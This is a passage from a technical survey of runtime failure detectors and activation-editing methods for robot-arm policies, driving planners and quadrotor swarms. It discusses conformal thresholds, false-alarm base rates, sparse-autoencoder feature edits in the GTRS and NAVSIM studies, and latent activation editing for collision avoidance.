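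These labels also mix the steps that lead to a failure with the steps after it, when the object may already be on the floor. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained their detector only on the steps before the failure in each failed run. When they included later steps or used only a short window before the failure, the detector gave fewer early warnings on their main simulated benchmark. They had a language model mark the failure times from video, at about one cent per failed run. Any mistakes in those times affect both the training and the test scores.

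A distance measure can work without failed runs. The engineer records activations during normal operation, calculates their mean μ and covariance Σ, and scores a new activation by its Mahalanobis distance:

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

A deviation adds more to the distance in directions where normal activations barely vary. If the standard deviation is 1 along one axis and 10 along another, a shift of 5 gives a distance of 5 along the first and 0.5 along the second. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines this distance with a check on whether the robot's successive action plans agree. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes an earlier monitor based on the same general idea, which flags any pattern of active neurons that did not occur in training.

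However, a system can handle unfamiliar inputs safely and fail on familiar ones, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) found that novelty scores predicted the failures of VAD, a driving planner, no better than guessing, or barely better. The scores' AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, was 0.50 for image features and 0.53 for bird's-eye-view features, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier trained on failures, which read activations closer to the planned path, reached 0.84.

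### Conformal thresholds

Many recent detectors set their threshold by conformal calibration. In its simplest form, the engineer takes n successful runs that played no part in training and records the highest score in each. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these values:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the false-alarm rate the engineer will accept. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, k is 95. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. *SAFE* and *FailureSpot* (2026) vary the threshold over the run because scores naturally rise and fall during a task.

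The guarantee limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in a successful run, but not the chance of missing a failure. A robot arm that completes 500 tasks a day could raise false alarms on 25 of them and still meet a 5% limit. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a threshold set from any one of them may produce more false alarms than the limit allows.

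A detector calibrated to a chosen false-alarm rate can exceed that rate when conditions change. On tasks left out of calibration, *SAFE* exceeded its intended rate on three of five benchmarks. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calibrated detectors for a towel-folding robot, then gave the robot a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it. In such altered conditions, some detectors flagged almost every run, including the successful ones. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this by adding altered scenes and instructions to both training and calibration.

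Podolinsky and colleagues use a stricter procedure that looks for a threshold that, with 90% confidence, keeps false alarms below one limit and the share of failures caught in time above another. If no threshold qualifies, the procedure returns none, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 calibrations for most of the limits they tried. When it did return a threshold, both limits held every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for ordinary conformal thresholds.

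### Results on robot arms

On simulated tasks not seen in training, *SAFE* reached an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best distance measure. On new tasks with a real robot arm, no method exceeded 0.64, possibly because the failures there were more varied.

AUROC gives full credit for an alarm that arrives too late. Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as detected only if the alarm comes no later than the failure. They average the detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, so raising alarms at random at the start of runs would score 20%. When the robot had to use a skill absent from training, their detector scored 39.0% and the recurrent version of *SAFE* scored 30.1%. On a real robot doing new tasks, the scores were 25.8% and 25.1%, so neither detector gave much useful warning.

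Xu and colleagues trained failure detectors only on successful runs, using the robot's state, its encoded camera images and in some cases its planned actions. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs not flagged, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. These figures are for the best of several scoring methods in each setting, so a method chosen in advance would probably do worse.

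### Results on driving planners

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, attached probes to three frozen planners driving in closed loop in a simulator. They labelled the two seconds before each collision, red-light or stop-sign violation, or departure from the route. The planners hold separate tokens for other road users, the car itself and the map. The probe gives each token a linear score ℓ_n and combines the N scores:

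g = τ log((1/N) Σ exp(ℓ_n/τ))

The result lies between the average and the highest score, so one high-scoring token can raise it even in a crowded scene. A smaller τ brings it closer to the highest score.

The researchers fixed the thresholds on one set of routes and tested on another. For comparison, they also ran a monitor that watches for sudden changes in the planner's recent paths and controls:

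| Planner | Monitor | Failures caught in advance | Safe frames with an alarm | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Activations | 43.7% | 5.2% | 0.62 s |
| DriveTransformer | Plan changes | 60.1% | 4.3% | 0.71 s |
| UniAD | Activations | 76.5% | 5.7% | 1.16 s |
| UniAD | Plan changes | 55.7% | 4.8% | 0.73 s |
| VAD | Activations | 81.2% | 5.8% | 1.40 s |
| VAD | Plan changes | 69.8% | 4.4% | 1.07 s |

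The average warning time counts each missed failure as zero seconds. For the failures that the activation probes detected, the warning averaged 1.4 to 1.7 seconds. A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds to stop. After 1.5 seconds of braking it would still be moving at 6 m/s, so a warning this short would often reduce the severity of a collision but not prevent it.

### Whether the monitor needs activations

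Monitoring DriveTransformer's plan worked better than monitoring its activations. Advani and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly, using VAD on recorded drives. They gave one monitor the planner's activations and the other only the car's motion, the route instruction and the planned path.

| Failure | Activations | Motion, instruction and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path more than 2 m from the human driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
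| Path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Path passes within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |

The scores are AUROC. The first comparison favours the outside monitor because the definition of failure includes the planned path. The second result is more surprising because that monitor had no map. Adding activations did not clearly improve the scores in either case.

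Some of the high scores come from recognising the type of manoeuvre. For errors in the car's final heading, predicting from the route instruction alone scored 0.795, because such errors are common in turns. Within sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance.

Liang and colleagues found the opposite for VAD in closed loop, where activations scored 0.853 and a trained plan-change monitor scored 0.790. But that monitor did not use the full combination of motion, instruction and path that worked well for Advani and colleagues. On DriveTransformer, the tokens for the car itself gave almost the same average warning as all the tokens together, so a large part of the signal may concern the car's own motion, which is easy to measure from outside. An engineer working on a driving planner should therefore build the outside monitor first and add activations only if they improve it in closed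 loop.

Activations look more useful for robot arms. In Podolinsky and colleagues' test on new skills, the activation detector scored 39%, while two monitors that relied on the robot's actions scored 22% and 14%. *VLA-Scope* (2026) combines both kinds of signal.

According to Ferreira and colleagues, monitors that check only the camera image are good at detecting sensor faults and unusual lighting, but they can't easily predict whether a particular network will process an image correctly. Activations contain more of that information, but there is no agreed way to choose which layer to monitor, and the best layer varies between datasets.

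A monitor can also check outputs against a written rule. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested one such monitor, FAME, on a pedestrian detector in simulation. The detector had to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke this rule in 31 without any internal sign of trouble. FAME flagged 29 of those 31 (93.5%) and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios.

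The monitor detected 93.5% of failed scenarios, but this figure doesn't measure how many dangerous moments it caught or crashes it prevented. With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 79% and 98%. The false-alarm rate could be as high as 3% of ordinary scenarios. The monitor also checks nearly the same rule that defines a failure, so a high detection rate is unsurprising. In the two failures it missed, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the rule did not cover such errors.

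### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one step in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor raises an alarm on 98% of dangerous steps and 0.7% of safe ones. The share of alarms that are true is

(0.0001 × 0.98) / (0.0001 × 0.98 + 0.9999 × 0.007) ≈ 0.014

Only about 1.4% of alarms are true. At 10 steps a second, there are about 250 false alarms an hour. Catching every dangerous step would barely raise the 1.4%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 safe steps.

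Existing monitors are far from a false-alarm rate low enough for driving. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020), which reports false alarms on a physical race track, calls a rate such as 1% unacceptable for driving. Liang and colleagues' probes raised alarms on more than 5% of safe frames. At 10 frames a second, that would be more than 1,800 false alarms in an hour of safe driving.

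In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran into the same problem with a robot policy. They blocked part of the camera image and trained a linear probe to pick out the steps shortly before a failure. It reached an AUROC of 0.972, but the training and test runs shared tasks, starting positions and a random seed, which probably inflates the score. With the image unblocked, the probe still raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run. Some of these may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of these 100 runs.

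One remedy is to act only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur on 0.007³ of safe steps, or about once every 80 hours. The chance of detecting a danger that lasts three steps would fall only to 0.98³, or 94%, and the alarm would come 0.2 seconds later.

But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so whatever causes one false alarm usually causes the next. Suppose the overall rate is still 0.7%, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing to the next step. The 250 false alarms an hour then form about 25 bursts, and 81% of these last at least three steps. Requiring three in a row would still leave about 20 false alarms an hour. An engineer should therefore measure how long false alarms last in real runs before relying on this rule.

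The share of true alarms also depends on how often the policy fails. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate a lower bound for whole runs:

share of true alarms ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

Here π is the share of runs that fail, β is the guaranteed detection rate and α is the false-alarm limit. With β = 0.6 and α = 0.3, the bound is 67% if half of all runs fail, but 2% if 1 run in 100 does. A monitor that works well on an unreliable laboratory policy could therefore give mostly false alarms on a reliable one.

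### Choosing the response

If only 1.4% of alarms are true, there are about 71 false alarms for each true one. A response is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 71 times as much harm in a true alarm as it causes in a false one. Slowing slightly might pass this test, but braking hard on a motorway probably would not. Yang and Wang warn that unnecessary braking creates new hazards. The responses they list include reducing speed and leaving a larger gap, switching to a simpler backup controller, and making a controlled emergency stop. An engineer could set a low threshold for the mildest response and higher ones for the others.

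An alarm can also trigger a correction. In demonstrations by Podolinsky and colleagues, the system paused the policy, moved the gripper towards the right target and let the policy resume. These were selected examples, and they did not measure how often such corrections work. Their detector also predicts the type of failure, which could help to select the correction. An alarm, such as one from a classifier that predicts quadrotor collisions, could also trigger an activation edit, which would leave most ordinary steps unchanged.

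### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A detector trained on crashes and dropped objects learns which activations precede them. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal may cause neither, so the detector may miss the failure. For example, a detector trained on the CoinRun agent's deaths might not flag the agent running past the coin.

Existing failure labels only partly cover competent pursuit of an unwanted goal. Mahato and Ren count handling the wrong object as a failure, but they group it with drops and stalled progress. One of Podolinsky and colleagues' demonstrations comes closer, because the alarm sounded before a robot put a bowl in the wrong compartment. But it is a single example, and the policy may have misjudged the position rather than aimed for the wrong compartment. Neither Podolinsky and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, nor *SAFE* reports a separate test for this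 kind of failure.

The labels for such a test would record whether the policy reaches the intended goal or its stand-in. The test should include runs in which the policy skilfully pursues each goal, and put clumsy failures in a separate class so that the detector can't succeed by recognising clumsiness. Mini and colleagues' mazes would be a good place to start. A researcher could train a probe on activations from before the agent reaches the junction to predict whether it will go to the cheese or the corner. The probe would have to beat Mini and colleagues' regression on the layout of the maze.

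For a driving planner, the developer would first need a candidate goal to label. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) suggests a possible alternative, which is to decode how far a robot has got through its task and raise an alarm if its progress is not as expected. This needs no examples of failure. It might catch a robot that is doing something else, but only if the decoded progress refers to the assigned task rather than to whatever the robot is doing.

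## Finding and suppressing bad driving habits in a planner

Some driving planners consider thousands of possible paths, score each one and follow the best. A bad habit in such a planner should affect the scores, for example by giving a high score to a path that follows another car through a red light. In 2026, Motzkus and Bernhard edited features just before the scoring stage of one of these planners, and Gagvani and colleagues edited features in their single-camera planner. The edits changed the planned paths in both studies, but it is much less clear that they removed a bad habit.

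### Scoring thousands of paths

Motzkus and Bernhard mainly studied GTRS, a planner that Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*. Its generator turns random noise into 100 paths suited to the current scene. A scorer then rates these paths and a fixed list of 8,192 others against the camera images. In training, one version of the scorer uses a list of 16,384 paths and ignores a random half of them in each batch, which helps it rate paths it has never seen. A combination of six scorers won the NAVSIM v2 driving challenge.

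The scorer has a separate output, or head, for each quality of a path, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. The planner combines the heads' predictions to rank the paths.

A small edit to a planner's activations can change which path it picks. Suppose a fast path scores 0.80, a slower one scores 0.76, and one feature contributes 0.06 to the fast path's score and nothing to the slower path's. Removing the feature lowers the fast path's score to 0.74, so the planner picks the slower path. The planner would switch whether the feature represented a misleading cue or a general preference for speed, so the switch alone can't show that the edit corrected a bad habit.

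### What the benchmark rewards

Motzkus and Bernhard measured driving quality on NAVSIM. Its second version, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) describe in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, scores a path as follows:

EPDMS = C·A·D·L × (5P + 5T + 2K + 2H + 2E)/16

C measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, A whether it stays in the drivable area, D whether it drives in the right direction, and L whether it obeys traffic lights. P measures progress, T whether the car keeps a safe time to collision, K lane keeping, and H and E comfort. All range from 0 to 1. The benchmark ignores a violation if the human driver committed it too.

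This formula is lenient towards slow driving. Leaving the drivable area reduces the score to zero, but a path that makes no progress and gets full marks on everything else scores 11/16, or 0.69.

The planner receives one recorded moment and outputs a four-second path. A simple model of the car then follows that path to the end, and the planner gets no new images on the way. Other vehicles can react to the car, but pedestrians repeat their recorded movements. (In the first version of NAVSIM, as *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains, all other road users repeat their recorded movements.)

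An optional second stage tests whether the planner can recover from small deviations. Before any planner runs, software renders artificial camera views from positions around the place the human driver reached after four seconds. The planner produces a new path from each view, and the benchmark weights the results by

w = exp(−d²/2σ²)

Here d is the distance between the view's position and the end of the planner's first path, and σ² is 0.1. Before normalisation, a view half a metre away has a weight of 0.29 and a view one metre away has a weight of 0.007. The final score is the first-stage score times the weighted average from the second stage.

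This is still not closed-loop driving, because the planner replans at most once and from a view prepared in advance. Cao and colleagues compared the two-stage score with closed-loop results for 83 planners and found a correlation of 0.89, versus 0.83 for a single-stage score. But those planners received the true positions of other road users instead of camera images. The comparison also left out traffic lights, which the closed-loop simulator could not score, so the correlation is no evidence of how well NAVSIM measures a habit at red lights.

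### Naming and tracing features in GTRS

Motzkus and Bernhard named the features of their sparse autoencoder (SAE) by looking at the scenes that activated each one most strongly. They also grouped features that tended to be active together, which gave clusters for intersections and lane markings, for following other traffic and for straight roads. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour.

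They then traced each path's score back to the features and from there to the camera image. At each layer, the method divides the score in proportion to what each unit contributed:

R_i = R_out × z_i w_i / Σ_j z_j w_j

Here z_i is the unit's value, w_i is its weight and R_out is the amount to divide. If two features contribute 3 and −1 to a score of 2, they receive 3 and −1, which still add up to 2. A strongly active feature can count against the path the planner chooses, as a feature for the yellow markings at left turns did in one scene where the chosen path went straight on.

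The maps of relevant pixels were less reliable. Some features concern lighting or the whole layout of a scene, which a map can't show well, and the structure of GTRS's image network tends to make the maps highlight the centre of the picture whatever the feature represents. Removing inputs gave clearer results. Removing the rear camera from iPad, the other planner in the study, did not change the features at all, so iPad probably doesn't use that camera.

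The researchers linked features to heads using attribution patching followed by exact replacement. The features for a car ahead influenced every head, not only the traffic-light head, and some of this influence is desirable. When the researchers repeated the analysis on paths that would probably hit the car ahead, the same features had a much stronger effect on the collision scores. Deleting these features everywhere could therefore make the planner worse at avoiding the car.

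The influence on the traffic-light head looks more like a shortcut, since a close lead car often means the planner is approaching a junction. However, the researchers based this analysis on only the ten scenes that activated each feature most strongly. Traffic-light scores are also hard to interpret because the head gives the maximum score when there is no traffic light, so a high score can mean the planner recognised a green light or detected no light.

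### Zeroing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard next set three features (177, 59 and 71) to zero on every frame. They chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and the other two because they were closely correlated with it and also influenced several heads.

| Measure | SAE inserted, no edit | Three features zeroed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (EPDMS) | 0.496 | 0.593 | +0.096 |
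| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 | −0.100 |
| Safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 | +0.066 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 | +0.054 |
| Stays in drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 | +0.130 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 | +0.070 |
| Obeys traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 | +0.0002 |

Most of the gain comes from avoiding scores of zero, as the share of paths that left the drivable area fell from 25.4% to 12.5%. The loss of progress lowers the weighted average by only about 0.03, and the better time to collision offsets about 0.02 of that.

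The edit did not test the shortcut at traffic lights, because Motzkus and Bernhard left in place feature 58, the lead-car feature they single out for its influence on the traffic-light score. They don't explain what features 177, 59 and 71 represent, so the study doesn't identify a habit that the edit was meant to remove. Traffic-light violations were already so rare that the benchmark could hardly have shown an improvement, with about 13 per 10,000 paths before the edit and 11 after it.

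The gain may also not appear on new scenes. The paper reports results on "the NAVSIM evaluation dataset" but doesn't mention a separate set of scenes for choosing the features. If the researchers chose them on the same scenes, the reported gain is probably too high, especially if they tried other combinations first.

Inserting an SAE can also raise the score by itself. With the best SAE from the earlier comparison inserted and nothing zeroed, the planner scored 0.552, about 40% of the way from the original planner's 0.524 to the edited version's 0.593. It is not obvious why a slightly inaccurate copy of the activations would improve driving, so some of these differences may be accidental.

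Motzkus and Bernhard's planner was also weak before the edit. It scored 0.605 on NAVSIM's older scoring formula, and 0.690 after the edit. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, ran GTRS on the standard scenes with the older formula. It scored 0.899 overall and stayed in the drivable area 97.6% of the time. On NAVSIM's hardest scenes, Li and colleagues' published results show every version of GTRS staying in the drivable area at least 95% of the time on real images and at least 88% on artificial ones.

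Different scenes or versions of GTRS could explain part of this gap. Inserting the SAE can't explain much of it, because that lowered the overall score by only 0.028. The edit may have partly compensated for a fault in one copy of GTRS, and it might not help a copy that works properly.

### Red lights, stop signs and pedestrians

Gagvani and colleagues' image-edit test changes something in a scene that a driver should react to. They took 1,000 scenes from Waymo's dataset of unusual driving situations. For each scene, an object detector listed what was visible and a vision-language model proposed one suitable change, such as adding a pedestrian to a scene with a crossing. An image editor then made the change, and the planner's other inputs stayed the same.

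This produced 615 edited images. In 193 of them a green light turned red, in 145 a pedestrian appeared and in 46 a stop sign appeared. Some edits were flawed. In one, the editor placed a stop sign oddly and deleted some parked cars. In another, it put the pedestrian on a pavement away from the car's path.

The researchers recorded how much each feature of their SAE rose or fell after an edit to the image. In a separate test, they increased one feature at a time and measured how hard the planned path braked. If a feature makes the planner stop at red lights, it should rise when the light turns red, and increasing it should cause braking. The effect on braking had the expected sign in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between the two measurements was 0.172, so a feature's response to the image explains only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking.

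A planner's ability to stop for a red light is a poor basis for choosing which feature to edit, because this reaction may depend on many features acting together. If it does, increasing one of them would reproduce little of the stopping behavior.

Some features control braking reliably. Increasing feature 137 by the largest amount tested raised braking by 0.7 standard deviations on average, and braking rose in all 64 scenes tested. However, this feature belongs to a group that is most active when the car is driving fast on a straight road, so it may control speed in general and have no special connection to lights or pedestrians.

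The other three groups were most active in left turns, right turns and slow straight driving, respectively. Together, the four groups identified the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy. This is less impressive than it sounds because the instruction is one of the planner's inputs and strongly influences the features.

### A second scorer that uses the features

Gagvani and colleagues also used the features to improve the planner's choice of path. They trained a small network, the adapter, to predict the error in each path's score, and added that prediction to the score. The original planner stayed frozen and produced the same 50 paths.

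| Input to the adapter | Reduction in average distance from the human driver's path | Average rank of the chosen path out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | – | 16.7 |
| Original activations | 2.74% | 16.2 |
| Untrained encoder, trained with the adapter | 2.86% | 16.1 |
| SAE features | 3.44% | 15.6 |

The adapter without sparse features achieved 80% of the improvement. The planner's average distance from the human path was 1.40 metres, so the full reduction is about 5 centimetres, of which the sparse features account for about 1. The researchers report only one result for each version, so it is hard to know whether a second training run would reproduce that 1-centimetre gain.

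The adapter was designed to match the human driver's path, so it improves accuracy in general. In one example it selected a path that stayed at a red light, where the original scorer would have driven into the junction, but the study doesn't report whether it reduces such errors overall. All of these tests were open-loop.

### Speed as a direction in motion forecasting

Motion forecasters predict where road users will go from their past movements, a map and the state of the traffic lights. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) steered three of these networks. To find a direction for speed, they paired activations from fast and slow road users, subtracted one from the other and took the main direction of the differences. They then multiplied this direction, called a control vector, by a strength τ and added it to the activations.

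The forecast speed changed almost in proportion to τ. Within a range of ±50%, the correlation was 0.988, and it rose to 0.993 when the researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to refine the vector. With the refined vector, setting τ to −50 made the predicted movement about 50% slower. The method depends on how clearly the network represents speed. The correlation fell to 0.877 in a similar network trained on another dataset, where a probe identified the speed class 75% of the time instead of 95%.

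Taş and Wagner then tested whether the vector could help when traffic moves differently than in the training data. They slowed the recorded future movements by about half. The average error of the best forecast rose to 3.27 metres without steering and was 1.17 metres with τ at −50. Settings of −30 and −70 also helped, though less. This was an easy case because the researchers knew that everything had slowed by half and could set τ to match, while real traffic would rarely change so evenly.

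The vector is also less specific than its name suggests. It is only 11 degrees from both the acceleration vector and the vector that turns a pedestrian into a vehicle, and all three lead to faster movement. A feature that seems to represent "car ahead" or "junction" in a planner could likewise have most of its effect through speed.

### A corrected habit or a more cautious car

The GTRS edit seems to have made the planner more cautious more than it corrected a bad habit. Progress fell by 16% of its earlier value while nearly every measure of safety improved, and Motzkus and Bernhard describe the edited planner as more conservative. A planner that covers less distance in four seconds has fewer chances to leave the road or enter the wrong lane. But in their examples the edited planner also kept to its lane more often, so the edit may have improved its choice of route as well.

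Steering a planner can raise its NAVSIM score without reducing progress. Zheng and colleagues trained a planner to imitate the driving styles of six other planners, then adjusted the strength of each style at run time by scaling the change it makes to the activations. With one style at 75% strength, the score rose from 0.912 to 0.947. Collisions fell and progress improved from 86.7% to 90.5%, although the car also accelerated and braked harder. This method takes more work than zeroing a feature because each style needs its own training.

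Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, come closer to fixing a specific failure. They edited groups of features in a driving world model, a network that predicts both the coming scene and the car's actions, and prevented simulated at-fault collisions, but only in two selected scenes, both from the data they had used to match features to objects. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a review, similarly criticizes explanations based on such networks' internal variables for typically showing "local sensitivity rather than closed-loop guarantees". No one appears to have published a closed-loop or on-road test of a feature edit in a driving planner.

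An easy first test would use NAVSIM as it is. GTRS predicts progress separately, so an engineer could give that prediction less weight until the unedited planner's progress falls to 0.538, the same as the edited planner's. If the slowed planner also stays in the drivable area 87.5% of the time, zeroing the three features did no more than a preference for slower paths would. If it stays there clearly less often, the features matter for a reason other than slowing the planner.

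To find out whether an edit can remove the traffic-light habit, the engineer needs closed-loop scenes that separate the light from the lead car:

- a red light with no car ahead
- a red light with a car ahead that stops
- a red light with a car ahead that drives through
- a green light, with and without a car ahead

The edit should remove the lead-car features only from the input to the traffic-light head. The engineer should choose the features on one set of drives and test them on another. The engineer should compare the edited planner with the original planner, the planner with an unedited SAE, the slowed planner and a version with randomly chosen active features removed. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) used the random-feature control on robot policies in closed loop.

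If the edit corrects the habit, the car will stop more often behind a driver who runs the red light and will still drive normally on green. If the edit only adds caution, the car will slow down in all the scenes, and the slowed planner will do about as well as the edited one. If the original planner stops in 70% of the scenes where the car ahead runs the light, a test with about 120 such scenes for each version would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 85%.

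The tools for this mostly exist. *DRIFT* (2026) trained a planner on NAVSIM data and tested it in closed loop in the AlpaSim simulator. Access to the edited planners is a bigger obstacle. In November 2026, Tao and colleagues found that Gagvani and colleagues had released their code and four SAEs, but found no public code or SAEs for the GTRS study. Repeating the GTRS study would require training a new SAE, in which features 177, 59 and 71 would not have the same meaning.

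## Steering quadrotor policies away from collisions

Crashes do little harm to palm-sized quadrotors, so researchers can test activation edits on them in closed loop, in simulation and in real flight. A group at the University of Southern California has done so in two studies of the same frozen policy. In *Latent Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the policy's collisions. Das and colleagues (2026) used the affine edits introduced earlier to make the drones follow set speeds, hold a formation and stay out of view of cameras.

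In *Collision Avoidance and Navigation for a Quadrotor Swarm*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained the policy by reinforcement learning. Each drone runs its own copy, which receives the drone's motion, its position relative to its goal, the relative positions and velocities of the two nearest drones, and nine distances to nearby obstacles, taken on a 3-by-3 grid around the drone. It receives no language or camera images. The policy outputs a thrust for each of the four rotors. Its reward falls with distance from the goal and penalizes collisions, flying too close to other drones and unstable flight. Training already replayed the moments before collisions, and Das and colleagues report that more retraining did not remove the remaining failures.

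In both studies, eight drones flew among fixed obstacles in a 10-metre cube, in the simulator described in *QuadSwarm* (Huang, Batra and colleagues, 2023). In its simple collision model, drones that collide bounce apart and can fly on, so a few unstable drones can add many collisions to the total.

### Making danger seem nearer

Latent Activation Editing (LAE) needs a classifier to decide when to edit and a second network to supply the new activation. To train both, Das and colleagues recorded activations while the policy flew and labelled each step t by its time to collision:

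unsafe if 0 ≤ t_c − t ≤ H for some collision time t_c, otherwise safe

They label the last H = 250 steps before each collision as unsafe, which is 2.5 seconds at the real drones' rate of 100 steps a second. The classifier reads the policy's 30-value layer and gets about 98% of labels right.

The second network is a small recurrent model E, trained only on the steps before collisions. It receives a short history of activations h and learns to predict the activation m steps later, or at the moment of collision if that comes sooner:

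minimise Σ ‖E(h_{t−n}, …, h_t) − h_{t*}‖², where t* = min(t + m, t_c)

In flight, activations that the classifier labels safe pass through unchanged. After three unsafe activations in a row, the model's prediction replaces the current one. With m at 10, the policy receives the activation predicted for a tenth of a second later on the path to a crash, so it starts to evade earlier. A drone flying at 1 m/s covers 10 centimetres in that time, twice its radius.

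The researchers tested this on 2,600 starting configurations and compared it with other ways of producing the replacement:

| Edit | Total collisions | Runs without a collision | Drones that reached their goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,623 | 0 | 58% |
| Recurrent model (LAE) | 583 | 2,175 | 64% |
| Transformer instead of recurrent model | 612 | 2,062 | 63% |
| Closest stored activation from before a crash | 2,678 | 1,307 | 61% |
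| Steering SAE features | 2,896 | 1,320 | 62% |
| Compression with Barlow Twins | 3,355 | 919 | 61% |
| Compression with UMAP | 3,766 | 491 | 59% |
| Compression with an autoencoder | 37,749 | 215 | 59% |

LAE cut collisions by 89.6% and made 83.7% of the runs collision-free (the paper reports 82.7%, which doesn't match its own count). The results were similar in ten repeats of the test with the simulator's random noise restored.

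Using stored activations halved the number of collisions, even though it involves no prediction, only looking up what the policy computed in an earlier approach to a crash. This result supports the idea behind the method. Compression, which was meant to pull unsafe activations back towards safe ones, helped less or made things much worse.

The success rate improved far less than the collision rate. The 2,600 runs contain 20,800 individual drone flights, and about 7,500 of these still failed with LAE. If each collision involves at most two drones, the 583 collisions can account for at most 1,166 failures, so about 30% of the drones must have neither collided nor reached their goals. The figures don't show whether the edit caused this, because the unedited policy had enough collisions to account for all of its failures.

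The comparison omits a simpler method, which is to subtract a few centimetres from the obstacle distances in the policy's inputs whenever the classifier raises an alarm. If this worked as well as editing activations, there would be little reason to edit them for this purpose.

### How easily the edit goes wrong

The 30-value layer keeps information about the drone's own motion separate from information about neighbours and obstacles. LAE replaces only the values for neighbours and obstacles. Changing this choice, or either of the time settings, had large effects:

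| Setting | Total collisions |
|---|---|
| Chosen settings | 583 |
| Label only the last 0.5 seconds as unsafe | 1,124 |
| Predict 0.3 seconds ahead instead of 0.1 | 60,547 |
| Also replace the values for the drone's own motion | 67,951 |

Editing the next layer, where the two kinds of information have mixed, was even worse. A policy can still fly with false information about an obstacle, but it may lose control if the false information is about its own tilt or spin.

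The look-ahead time is the more worrying setting because a harmful value may not look wrong in advance. Tripling it to 0.3 seconds turned a 90% reduction in collisions into a tenfold increase. The researchers seem to have chosen the settings on the same 2,600 configurations they used for the final result, since the best ablation result is identical to the final one. The reduction may therefore be somewhat smaller on new configurations.

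### The flights left out of the test

Das and colleagues selected 2,600 configurations in which the unedited policy had at least one collision. The test can therefore show that LAE prevents crashes, but not how often it causes them in flights that would otherwise have been safe.

The researchers explain that including safe flights would have inflated the results. They also argue that LAE rarely acts on them, because the classifier is 99.3% accurate on these flights and LAE edits only after several alarms in a row. They describe LAE's performance on safe flights as effectively identical to the unedited policy's.

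This is plausible, but the study reports no crash counts. An error rate of 0.7% means about ten false alarms per drone in a 15-second flight, and these tend to occur in consecutive steps. In the ordinary test flights of the 2026 study, the same policy collided in about 1% of episodes. If that rate applied here, LAE would rescue about 84 of the 100 flights in every 10,000 that would otherwise crash. It would cause more crashes than it prevented if it made more than about 1 in 120 of the other 9,900 flights crash.

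This would be easy to check because the researchers had already made the simulator deterministic, so an edited and an unedited flight from the same start are identical until the first edit. An engineer could fly both versions from randomly chosen starts and count the cases where only the edited one crashes. If there were no such cases among 360 flights that were safe without edits, the engineer could be 95% confident that the edits cause a crash in fewer than 1 in 120 such flights.

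### Scaling and shifting features at every step

LAE leaves the policy alone until it detects danger. In the 2026 study, Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing changes the activations at every step. An SAE turns the 30-value activation into features z, and a small steering policy chooses a multiplier m_j and an offset c_j for each feature j in a selected set S:

z′_j = m_j z_j + c_j if j is in S

z′_j = z_j otherwise

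The decoded result replaces the original activation. In the experiments, multipliers stayed between 0.5 and 10 and offsets between −0.1 and 0.1.

To choose S for a behaviour such as flying at a given speed, Das and colleagues measured how strongly each feature correlates with that behaviour on several separate sets of flights. They scored each feature by its average correlation strength minus the standard deviation across sets, which favours consistent features.

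No one knows the correct edit in advance, so the steering policy learns by reinforcement. Its reward at each step is

r = r_task − 2·[C > 0] − 50C

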